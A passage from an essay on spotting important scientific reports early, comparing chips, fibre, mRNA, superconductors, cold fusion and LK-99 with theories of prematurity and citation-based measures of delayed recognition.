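Six more cases provide some of the contrast missing from Patel's three successes. A forecast about computer chips, a proposal for glass fibre and a study of modified RNA each came before a major technology. Claims of cold fusion and of superconductivity in a material called LK-99 failed. An earlier superconductor paper was correct, and physicists celebrated it within months, but the technology that followed has so far been modest.

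### Computer chips and glass fibre

An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and other components. Putting more components on a circuit lowers the cost of each one, until so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) that the cost per component was then lowest at about 50 components per circuit. He said that this number had roughly doubled every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

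Gordon Moore drew his trend line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he considered what might stop the trend. With the spacing that engineers already used, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. He argued that heat could escape from the flat surface of the chip, and that making fewer faulty circuits would take engineering effort but no new research. The circuits already had buyers, including the armed forces and the Apollo moon programme, and most makers of commercial computers were designing or building machines that used them.

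Moore was also good at foreseeing uses, whereas Silliman could not suggest any for gasoline. Moore expected electronic controls for cars, portable personal communications and home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer".

In 1975 Moore said that the industry had achieved his projection, but he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Yearly doubling from 65,000 components in 1975 would have given about 68 billion by 1995, when an Intel Pentium processor had nearly 5 million transistors. Doubling every two years would have given about 67 million, which is still too high for a processor, although memory chips were denser. The Computer History Museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip makers worked to keep up with it. A reader in 1965 could have checked Moore's arguments about silicon, but could hardly have foreseen that effort.

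The fibre proposal of 1966 depended on a material that nobody had made. Telephone companies hoped to send signals by laser light, but glass absorbed too much of it. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), with every 10 dB meaning a tenfold drop in light. The glass fibres of the day lost about 1,000 dB per kilometre, according to Physics Today's *2009 Nobel Prize in Physics honors developments in information technology* (2009). In his Nobel lecture, *Sand from Centuries Past*, Kao (2009) gave 200 dB for the clearest glass. At either figure, almost no light would get through a kilometre.

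At Bell Labs, the leading industrial laboratory in the field, a young scientist suggested glass fibre to his boss, Rudolf Kompfner. Kompfner asked how clear the best available glass was and, after hearing the answer, told him to forget it. Charles Kao, at Standard Telecommunications Laboratories (STL) in England, asked instead how clear glass could become. According to Hecht's *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision Of Charles Kao*, the glass specialist Harold Rawson told Kao that impurities caused the absorption and that purer glass should lose less than 20 dB per kilometre. At a loss of 20 dB, 1% of the light remains after a kilometre, enough for a telephone link with amplifiers every few kilometres.

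Kao and his colleague George Hockham set a target loss of 20 dB per kilometre in *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies* (Kao and Hockham, 1966). They expected glass to reach it once its iron content fell to one part per million. They also estimated that scattering, which would remain even in pure glass, might cause a loss of as little as 1 dB per kilometre. Kao quotes their conclusion that the material problem was "difficult but not impossible to solve".

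Most specialists doubted Kao's idea. His former boss had told him he was off on a "wild goose chase", and Bell Labs kept working on hollow pipes. But the British Post Office, which ran the telephone system, began its own research. Keck, in *Through a glass brightly*, says British officials asked Corning, an American glass maker, on 17 June 1966 for fibre with a loss below 20 dB. Kao had presented the idea in London that January, but his paper did not appear until July. So some of the most important readers had acted before an outsider could find the paper in a journal.

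In 1969 Kao and a colleague published a measurement of about 5 dB per kilometre in very pure glass, which won over many sceptics. Corning made a fibre with a loss of 17 dB per kilometre in 1970, and the first generation of commercial systems followed in 1976. *Ultimate low-loss single-mode fibre at 1.55 μm* (Miya, Terunuma and colleagues, 1979) reported a loss of 0.20 dB per kilometre.

### Modified RNA

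Messenger RNA carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó had long wanted to use artificial messenger RNA to make cells produce proteins that treat disease, but such RNA can provoke the immune system. In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues, 2005), she and her co-workers at the University of Pennsylvania replaced some of the building blocks of RNA with chemically modified versions that occur in nature. They added the RNA to human immune cells and measured the inflammatory proteins the cells released.

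Modified RNA provoked a much weaker response. In a molecule of 1,571 building blocks, three to six modified ones had a detectable effect, and 14 to 29 cut the response by about half. The researchers did not test a vaccine or a treatment, and they mentioned therapeutic RNA only in the last clause of their discussion. The university's own account (Penn Medicine, 2005) presented the result as explaining how the immune system tells the body's RNA from foreign RNA.

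Three journals rejected the paper, and one called it "an incremental advancement", Pederson writes in *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. One of the three was *Nature*, whose editors rejected it without sending it to reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. But *Immunity*, which published the paper, was not an obscure journal. The London Review of Books' *Bursectomised Chickens and Other Breakthroughs* contrasts *Immunity* with *Poultry Science*, which published a landmark paper on antibodies in 1956 after *Science* rejected it.

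At least one outsider seems to have recognised the paper's importance early. Derrick Rossi, then a stem-cell researcher at Stanford, read it in 2005 and later helped found Moderna, one of the companies that made COVID-19 vaccines from modified RNA. He has said that he thought the paper groundbreaking when he read it. He said this after the vaccines had succeeded, so hindsight bias may have affected his memory. His later use of messenger RNA in stem-cell research is better evidence that he saw the paper's importance.

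The vaccines also required work that Karikó's group had not done. Pederson, who discloses owning Moderna stock, stresses that a Canadian company supplied tiny fat particles to deliver the RNA and that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health stabilised the viral protein that the vaccines use. Fifteen years passed before large trials succeeded. This is an example of delayed recognition, which citation records can measure across many papers.

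### Two superconductors and cold fusion

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. In 1986 the highest such temperature known was about 23 kelvin, or 23 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found that the resistance of a ceramic containing copper began to fall sharply at around 30 kelvin. Their paper's title, "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba–La–Cu–O System", was suitably cautious, because they had not yet shown that the material expelled magnetic fields, the other standard sign of superconductivity.

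Groups in Tokyo and Houston confirmed the discovery before the end of the year. Early in 1987 physicists found a related ceramic that worked at about 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen, and Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn. Many people expected a technological revolution, but the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into long wires. Most hospital scanners still use older metal superconductors cooled to much lower temperatures. The newer materials are used in some power cables and in magnets for experimental fusion reactors, so they could still become more important.

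In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Fusion on that scale should have produced enough neutrons to endanger anyone in the room. The pair reported only about a billionth of that number, so anyone who knew some nuclear physics could see at once that something was wrong.

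Some laboratories announced confirmations of cold fusion within weeks. One, at Georgia Tech, withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector had been responding to heat. Careful attempts elsewhere to replicate the result failed, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive.

In July 2023 researchers in Seoul posted a paper online about LK-99, a lead-based material that they said superconducted at ordinary pressure up to at least 400 kelvin (127 °C). They reported a sharp drop in resistance and a sample that partly levitated over a magnet. *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, a forum thread, lists their affiliations as a private company, the Quantum Energy Research Centre, and a graduate school at Korea University.

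The ingredients of LK-99 were common, so other laboratories could start testing it at once. By mid-August 2023 several groups had found that it was not a superconductor. Copper sulphide, an impurity from the production process, explained the drop in resistance, because its resistance changes abruptly at nearly the same temperature. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial levitation.

### What the prediction markets made of LK-99

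People bet on LK-99 while the experiments were still under way, so there is a record of what they thought before the results were known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price gives a rough probability of that event. Polymarket's *Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?* (2023) drew 1,041 traders and about $5 million in trades. Its contracts would pay out if at least two independent groups replicated the results by the end of 2023.

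Prices on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi rose to between 40% and 60%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), a blog post written after the excitement had passed. Forecasters on Metaculus, where people make predictions without trading, were more doubtful. In Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), the combined forecast of 417 people was 10%.

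Part of the gap came from the wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* pointed out at the time that Metaculus asked about the first attempt, while other sites asked whether any attempt would succeed. The two forecasts can be consistent if a first attempt was likely to miss a real effect. Someone who gave LK-99 a 45% chance of being real, and the first attempt a 10% chance of confirming it, would expect that attempt to miss a real effect nearly four times in five (0.10 / 0.45 is about a 22% chance of detecting it). This isn't absurd for a material that is hard to make, but it is rather pessimistic.

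Astral Codex Ten said prices were high because there were too few well-informed traders to outweigh people who wanted something exciting to be true or had caught the excitement on social media. This is plausible, but one outcome can't show that a price of 45% was wrong, since events with that probability fail more often than not. A better argument against the price is that physicists had seen many claims of room-temperature superconductivity, and none had held up.

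Forecasters did become confident later. In Metaculus' *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), the combined forecast of 489 people ended at 0.1%, and the answer was no. But laboratories had already tried to replicate the result by then, so the forecast had little lead time. The first attempted replication was published by 1 August, although forecasters in Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023) had given only a 52% chance of this by 4 August.

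The table compares the six cases. "Settled" means that specialists could tell whether the main claim was right.

| Case | What was measured | What was missing | How specialists reacted | Time until settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip components, 1965 | Cheapest number of components, 1959–64 | Evidence that the trend would last | The industry later adopted it as a target | 10 years | Major technology |
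| Glass fibre, 1966 | Light loss in existing glass; effect of flaws, using microwaves | Fibre that lost less than 20 dB per km | Mostly sceptical until 1969 | 4 years | Major technology |
| Modified RNA, 2005 | Immune response of cells | Delivery, a stable viral protein, trials | Three journals rejected it; few noticed | 15 years | Vaccines |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1986 | Resistance falling at about 30 kelvin | Magnetic test; practical wire | Confirmed and celebrated it within months | Months for the physics; the technology is still open | Modest technology so far |
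| Cold fusion, 1989 | Unexplained heat | Enough neutrons or other fusion products | Rushed to repeat it, then rejected it | About 8 months | Failed |
| LK-99, 2023 | Drop in resistance; partial levitation | A pure sample with no resistance | Rushed to repeat it, then rejected it | About 4 weeks | Failed |

### Testing five possible marks

Five features might plausibly distinguish signal reports from others: a measured quantity instead of speculation, a stated threshold that others can check, quick independent repetition, an existing demand, and an author without a financial interest. To test these features, we count the chip, fibre and RNA papers as signal reports and the other three as not, though the classification of the ceramic superconductor paper is doubtful.

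| Mark | Cases it sorts correctly | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Chips, fibre, RNA | Ceramic superconductor, cold fusion, LK-99 |
| Stated threshold still to be reached | Chips, fibre, ceramic superconductor, cold fusion, LK-99 | RNA |
| Quick independent repetition | Cold fusion, LK-99 | Chips, fibre, RNA, ceramic superconductor |
| Existing demand | Chips, fibre, RNA | Ceramic superconductor, cold fusion, LK-99 |
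| No financial interest | RNA, cold fusion, LK-99 | Chips, fibre, ceramic superconductor |

All six reports contained measurements, so asking for a measured quantity does not separate them. Requiring a measurement of the thing on which the technology depended would rule out all six, and a report that included one would hardly be early. In 1966 nobody had made a fibre with a loss below 20 dB per kilometre, and in 2005 nobody had vaccinated a patient with modified RNA.

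The threshold test does best, classifying five cases correctly. Kao and Hockham named the loss that glass had to reach, and Moore gave both a number and a date. But this result depends on counting only thresholds that nobody had reached yet. The LK-99 paper also gave a checkable number, 400 kelvin, but reported it as already achieved, so LK-99 would pass too if any checkable number counted.

A report can also give a precise figure for a technology that fails. While STL was still considering hollow pipes, Charles Eaglesfield calculated that a silvered tube would lose 1.6 dB per kilometre, far less than Kao's target for glass. According to Hecht, the measured loss was more than 125 dB. Kao's figure was more credible because he had asked specialists what caused the loss in glass and whether anyone could remove it.

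Quick repetition is the best of the five at catching false discoveries, and it correctly excludes cold fusion and LK-99, but it misses all three signal reports. Nobody can repeat a ten-year trend in a few months. In France, Alain Werts reached conclusions similar to Kao's within months, according to Physics Today, but his work supported the argument without producing the glass. Even in 1970, engineers at STL and the Post Office wanted Corning's Robert Maurer to visit so they could verify his measurements, according to *The Clearest Glass in the World* in Optics and Photonics News. Most of the follow-up studies on modified RNA that Pederson lists from the next five years came from Karikó's own group.

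Repetition can also mislead, because another laboratory may reproduce an odd reading without confirming the explanation for it. Some early support for cold fusion came from repeated readings of this kind. The problem came up within days on Manifold's play-money market *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), whose creator wrote that people cared whether the material was a superconductor, not whether another group could get the same suspicious data.

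Demand existed in all six cases, since people already bought computers, telephone calls, medicines, superconducting magnets and electricity. Strong demand makes a true report more valuable, but it also draws attention to false ones. A reader could also be wrong about the source of demand. Bell Labs, for example, was developing the Picturephone, a video telephone that needed as much capacity as 96 voice calls. The Picturephone failed commercially, but fibre carried plenty of other traffic.

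Excluding authors with a financial interest would have meant ignoring Moore, whose employer sold chips, and Kao, whose employer's parent company sold telephone equipment. Optical Fibre History's *How the fibre communications revolution began* records that the parent company promoted fibre communication to the press in January 1966, claiming that a fibre could carry about 200 television channels or over 200,000 telephone calls. The same test does exclude LK-99, which had company authors, and cold fusion, for which the University of Utah was seeking patents. But it doesn't separate Silliman's sound report of 1855 from his California reports, because clients paid him for both.

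The RNA paper passes this test only if patents don't count. Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman patented uses of modified RNA, and vaccine makers licensed the technology, according to *Suppression of RNA recognition by toll-like receptors*, an entry in an online bibliography of medical history. Bednorz and Müller pass fairly easily, because IBM did not depend on selling superconductors.

The threshold's lead also depends on how one classifies a single paper, the 1986 report on superconducting ceramics. If these ceramics become a major technology, perhaps through fusion reactors, the paper will have been a signal report. The threshold would then sort only four cases correctly, the same number as measurement, demand and the absence of a financial interest, which would each rise from three. Repetition would rise from two to three.

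With five marks and only six cases, a reader could also combine the marks until they fit every case, so a perfect fit is weak evidence for a rule. For example, one could accept any report that either states a threshold still to be reached, or has authors with no financial interest and was not quickly repeated independently. This rule sorts all six cases correctly, but it is absurd because it counts quick confirmation against a report.

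One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim about a mark. The RNA paper refutes the claim that every signal report states a threshold, and cold fusion refutes the claim that unexplained measurements and a huge demand are enough to identify a signal report. The six cases cannot give a mark's precision, however, because they were chosen by hand. Half of them are signal reports, compared with one report in ten thousand in the invented example at the beginning, so any precision calculated from them would be far too high.

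Three failures are also far too few to estimate the threshold's false-alarm rate. The threshold picked out none of the three reports that count as failures here, but even if its real false-alarm rate were 60%, it would avoid all three in a random sample about 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064). With that false-alarm rate, a hit rate of two thirds and a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be about 0.011%, hardly better than picking reports at random. The six reports weren't a random sample either, because they are all famous and most failed reports are not.

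## Theories of why importance is hard to see early

Three journals turned down Karikó's RNA paper, and a manager at Bell Labs told a young colleague to forget about glass fibre. Some theorists think mistakes like these happen because the knowledge needed to recognise the work's importance does not exist yet, in which case reading more carefully would not have helped. Others think a report becomes important partly because of the attention it happens to attract after it appears.

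### Premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked whether it means anything to call a discovery "ahead of its time". He proposed that a discovery is premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. He left neglect out of the definition because the phrase would explain nothing if it meant only that people ignored the discovery.

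His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 work on the bacteria that cause pneumonia. These bacteria normally have a smooth capsule that protects them from an animal's defences, but one mutant strain cannot make the capsule and is fairly harmless. When Avery and his co-workers added an extract of normal bacteria to the mutants, some regained the ability to make capsules. Avery purified the active ingredient and showed that it was DNA, which was good evidence that genes are made of DNA.

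Geneticists knew about Avery's result but did little with it. In 1950 twenty essayists surveyed the first fifty years of genetics for a symposium. Only one gave Avery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the active ingredient was pure DNA. Stent attributes this neglect to chemists' belief at the time that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order. If so, DNA from every species would be identical, like starch, and could not carry different instructions for different organisms.

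By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that DNA's four units occur in unequal proportions that differ between species. Two years later Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. This was arguably weaker evidence than Avery's, because up to a fifth of the protein could have entered, but it convinced geneticists almost at once. The main change since 1944 was in what geneticists knew about DNA, which supports Stent's explanation.

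Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002) collects papers on Stent's idea by historians, scientists and others. The contributors started by asking why scientists reject some discoveries that later prove valid, a question that leaves out rejected claims that later proved wrong.

Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, also made Stent's definition of prematurity relative to a field. Avery's paper was useful to microbiologists, who soon repeated the experiment in other bacteria. Protein chemists suspected that a trace of protein was responsible for the result, even though enzymes that destroy protein had made no difference. The paper was premature for most geneticists, who worked on higher organisms and couldn't judge the chemistry, so they left the question alone.

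Stent thought people could identify premature claims when they were made. His example was a series of reports that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissue. Few brain researchers tried to check this, because nothing they knew about the brain explained how a molecule could store a memory. Stent called the theory premature "whether true or false", and said the same of extrasensory perception.

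These examples defend Stent against the charge of hindsight, but they also show that his test can't pick out signal reports, because it puts Avery's work on DNA in the same class as extrasensory perception. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, used "premature" differently, to describe discoveries that scientists neglect and that people later call ahead of their time. Under that definition, nobody can identify a premature discovery until it has succeeded. Lederberg also disputed Stent's main example in a reply that *Scientific American* did not publish. In *on premature discovery*, a memo to the magazine's editor, Lederberg (1973) urged him to treat the reply as an original article.

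Hook thinks scientists are right to ignore premature claims until someone finds other support for them. He follows the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose own work had once been rejected. During the First World War, Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental evidence. Leading authorities thought it ridiculous because it clashed with what they had just learned about electrical forces. A new theory of molecular forces made it plausible in the 1930s. Polanyi still defended his critics, arguing that researchers must presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong, or cranks would overwhelm them.

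Few claims turn out to be true, which supports Polanyi by giving scientists a reason to doubt them, but it does not justify skipping an easy test, such as the one a chemist could have made of Noddack's suggestion in 1934. Scientists also don't always ignore claims they can't connect to what they know. Cold fusion contradicted nuclear physics, yet many laboratories tried it at once because it would have been so valuable if real.

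### Uses that depend on other inventions

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that people could not foresee what inventions would be good for, even once the inventions worked. His main example is the laser. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the laser. The lawyers reasoned that light waves had never mattered to communications, so the invention had little to do with the telephone business.

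The lawyers were right about the laser alone, because carrying telephone calls over long distances also required clear glass fibre, which nobody could make in the early 1960s. Once engineers could make it, lasers and fibre together were far better than copper. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, and the first transatlantic fibre cable, in 1988, carried 40,000. To see the laser's importance for telephones, the lawyers would have had to foresee the invention of clear fibre too.

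Rosenberg gives several other reasons why uses are hard to foresee:

- New technologies start out crude. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against just over one for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.
- Inventors often have one narrow problem in mind. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump.
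- People think of a new system as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they expected railways to feed the canals.
- Someone has to notice a need. Marconi thought of radio as a way to send private messages to places without wires, such as ships.

Silliman's failure to find a use for gasoline fits this pattern, since nobody had yet built a car that ran on it.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he chose his cases because they became important. Failed predictions also make better stories than correct ones, so a collection like his can't show how often people foresee uses correctly. Rosenberg himself describes someone who did, David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education who pictured radio bringing news and music into every home and later led the company that did much to make this happen.

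It may also be easier to see that something will matter than to see how. If a device has twenty possible uses, each with an independent one-in-ten chance that the other inventions it needs will arrive, the probability that at least one use will succeed is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), though nobody can say which. If a report instead describes a single use that needs five further inventions, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving, the probability that all five arrive is only 33% (0.8⁵). These figures are invented, but on this reasoning a reader should count both the possible uses and the inventions each one still needs.

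Kao did something like this for optical fibre. He couldn't know who would make clear enough glass, but he worked out how clear it had to be. Rosenberg's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a reader to draw conditional conclusions, such as "if someone can purify glass, this will matter for telephones".

### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. He was arguing against theories, such as Marxism, that claimed to have found laws of historical development.

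The second step is the important one. Someone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. For example, to predict the invention of the wheel in full, you would have to describe a wheel, and so invent it. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can predict other things about it. Szilard could not describe fission in 1934, yet he knew what property his reaction needed. Moore forecast the growth of circuits without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Popper's argument is also consistent with giving a rough probability that researchers will solve a particular problem.

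The argument is even weaker against someone judging an existing report. After Hahn and Strassmann published, readers only had to work out the consequences of fission, not predict its discovery.

Popper's argument applies somewhat better when a report's importance depends on later discoveries, as Rosenberg thought it often does. Anyone judging Karikó's paper in 2005 faced this difficulty, because the vaccines needed further advances by other groups. The importance of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 depended more on measurements and engineering than on new discoveries, so the argument applies less to its readers.

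In a reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr said that science is no more predictable than technology and compared both to evolution. Biologists can't predict which species will appear, but they can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr did not count ruling out possibilities as prediction, but it is very useful to someone sorting reports, because rejecting impossible claims reduces false alarms.

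### Attention that attracts more attention

The theory of cumulative advantage puts more weight on luck. People notice what others have noticed, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. If so, even a perfect judge of quality will often fail to predict what succeeds. The theory is hard to test on historical cases because each happened only once.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided the problem by running several histories side by side. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

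The researchers divided the people who saw download counts among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. Each of the two experiments had about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the group that saw no counts. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, but in the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads.

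The researchers judged a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, since each world in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song. So for comparison, they split the group that saw no counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

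Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and it varied more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues suggest that even experts with good judgement fail to predict hits because the outcome isn't fixed in advance.

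The increase in the second experiment is hard to interpret, because people may click on whatever is at the top of a list, even if they don't care how popular it is. The two experiments also drew on different groups (women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second), though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. Neither problem affects the comparison within the first experiment, which is enough to show that seeing other people's choices made success less predictable.

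In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the best songs regained their popularity.

Unlike a song, a technology has to work. LK-99 received enormous attention, but other laboratories soon refuted the claim that it was a room-temperature superconductor. Attention can't make a false physical claim true, so the experiment with songs is probably little help in predicting whether a technology will be possible.

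Attention affects which correct reports people test and fund, and so how soon the technology arrives. When two rival technologies both work, attention can determine which one is adopted. It also affects which document people remember. Someone who read Baidu's 2017 paper on scaling could hardly have guessed that a later one from OpenAI would become far better known.

### Several discoverers at once

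The sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", discoveries that two or more people make independently. Such cases make discovery look less dependent on luck. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 of them in 1922, including the calculus and natural selection. Merton pointed out that scholars had also repeatedly rediscovered the idea that multiples are common.

If several people reach a result at about the same time, existing knowledge probably made it possible, and anyone with that knowledge may be able to see its importance. For example, the teams in Paris and New York that counted neutrons in March 1939 all understood why the number mattered. Mendel's laws of heredity were premature by Stent's test in 1865, when biologists knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to his hereditary units. By 1900 they knew about chromosomes, and several botanists arrived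 at his results within months of one another.

Stent was sceptical of multiple independent discoveries, which he said are rarely identical when examined closely. He thought that without Watson and Crick, others would have found the structure of DNA in pieces over months or years, with wrong proposals in between. When a discovery arrives in pieces, a reader might see one of them without recognising what the whole would look like.

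Reaching a result is different from understanding its importance, as McMillan and Abelson's paper on the first step towards plutonium shows. Independent groups can also make the same mistake, as researchers in Berlin and Paris did about the products of fission. A list of successful discoveries made independently by more than one group leaves out these shared mistakes.

Zuckerman and Lederberg describe another difficulty, "postmature" discoveries, which people later judge could have been made earlier. They argue that the discovery of sex in bacteria was one. If so, the knowledge needed for a discovery can be available for years without anyone using it.

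For an outsider, agreement between independent groups is still useful evidence, and unlike fame it can appear early. But it leaves little lead time, because by the time several groups are working on the same result, many specialists already know it matters.

### Who should recognise a report, and when

The five theories lead to different expectations about who will recognise a signal report and when. The last two columns compare these expectations with cases from the history of science and technology.

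| Theory | Who recognises it | When | A case that fits | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prematurity (Stent) | People whose field can connect it to accepted knowledge | Once someone supplies the missing link | Avery's DNA | Cold fusion, which drew attention at once |
| Unforeseen uses (Rosenberg) | People who know the other inventions it needs, or notice a need for it | As those inventions arrive | The laser | Sarnoff's early vision of radio |
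| Unpredictable knowledge (Popper) | People who can work out the consequences of known results | After the main discovery | Fission in 1939 | Moore's forecast of 1965 |
| Cumulative advantage | People who see that others are interested | After early attention, partly by chance | The fame of Kaplan's paper | LK-99, which failed despite its fame |
| Multiple discovery (Merton) | Several specialists on the same problem | At about the same time | Neutron counts in 1939 | The first step towards plutonium |

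The most practical advice about a neglected report comes from Stent's theory, which suggests writing down why the finding seems impossible and watching for that reason to disappear. In Avery's case, the reason was that DNA seemed to be the same in every species. Chargaff had shown by 1950 that it differs between species, so a geneticist who reread Avery's paper then could have been two years ahead of most colleagues. Stent, who had joined a leading genetics group in 1948, later wondered how his career would have gone if he had seen the importance of Avery's work then.

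## What citation, patent and stock-market records show

Stent's story of Avery's DNA paper is about delayed recognition, in which a paper gets little attention for years and then a great deal. One story can't show how often this happens, but citation databases can, because they record how many later papers cited each paper each year after it appeared. Researchers use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that get few citations for a long time and then a burst of them. Anthony van Raan of Leiden University introduced the term in 2004.

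### How common delayed recognition is

Estimates of how common "sleeping beauties" are depend on how long a paper must go unnoticed and how many citations it must get afterwards. In *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield found that scientists neglected 1.3 papers in every 10,000 at first and cited them heavily later. Van Raan and Winnink (2019) searched the citation histories of about 7.2 million publications for *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*. They estimated that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* found that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the less likely it is to become heavily cited.

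*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) gives every paper a score, called the beauty coefficient, instead of using fixed thresholds. The score compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its most-cited year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero, while one that gets almost no citations for years and then a sudden burst scores highly because it stays far below the line for so long.

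Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations a paper gets at age *t*, and let *t*ₘ be the age at which it gets the most, *c*ₘ. The height of the line at age *t* is

*ℓ*ₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t* / *t*ₘ,

and the beauty coefficient is

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ),

where the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *t* = *t*ₘ. Consider a paper with no citations for four years and then ten.

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
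|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a coefficient of 15. If the ten citations had come after ten empty years instead of four, the coefficient would have been 45. Early citations lower it sharply because the formula divides by them. Two citations in each of the three years before the burst would have reduced it from 15 to 4.5.

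Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences, some more than a century old. The scores ranged from about −12 to 11,600, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Most papers scored low, and the top 1% began at about 33. The researchers called sleeping beauties "not exceptional", meaning that delay varies continuously, not that long delays are common. *SciSciNet*, an open dataset, now gives the coefficient for 52.7 million articles.

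Chance does not seem to explain the longest delays. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers, letting papers cite only earlier ones, the highest score was 30. A real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. A simulation of cumulative advantage did not produce such extreme scores either.

The highest score belonged to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, whose citations rose sharply from 2002. Most of the top fifteen papers concern surfaces, small particles or thin films, and citations to many of them took off around the same time. Citations to a 1958 paper on making graphitic oxide took off in 2007, three years after physicists first isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. This fits Rosenberg's argument that an invention's uses depend on other inventions. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers got at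 least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline, so specialists in a paper's own field may be poorly placed to notice its potential.

Nobody can use the beauty coefficient to find a sleeping beauty early, because the score becomes high only after the burst of citations. In its fourth year, the hypothetical paper above had a record of 0, 0, 0, 0 and a coefficient of zero, like every other uncited paper.

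In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured the novelty of papers from 2001 by their reference lists, which a reader can check on the day a paper appears. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if the two journals had little in common. Only about 11% of papers made any new pair. The most novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but not in the first three years, so anyone who judges papers by their early citations will tend to miss them. Their citation counts also varied more, so a reader who chose novel papers would have found more great successes and more failures.

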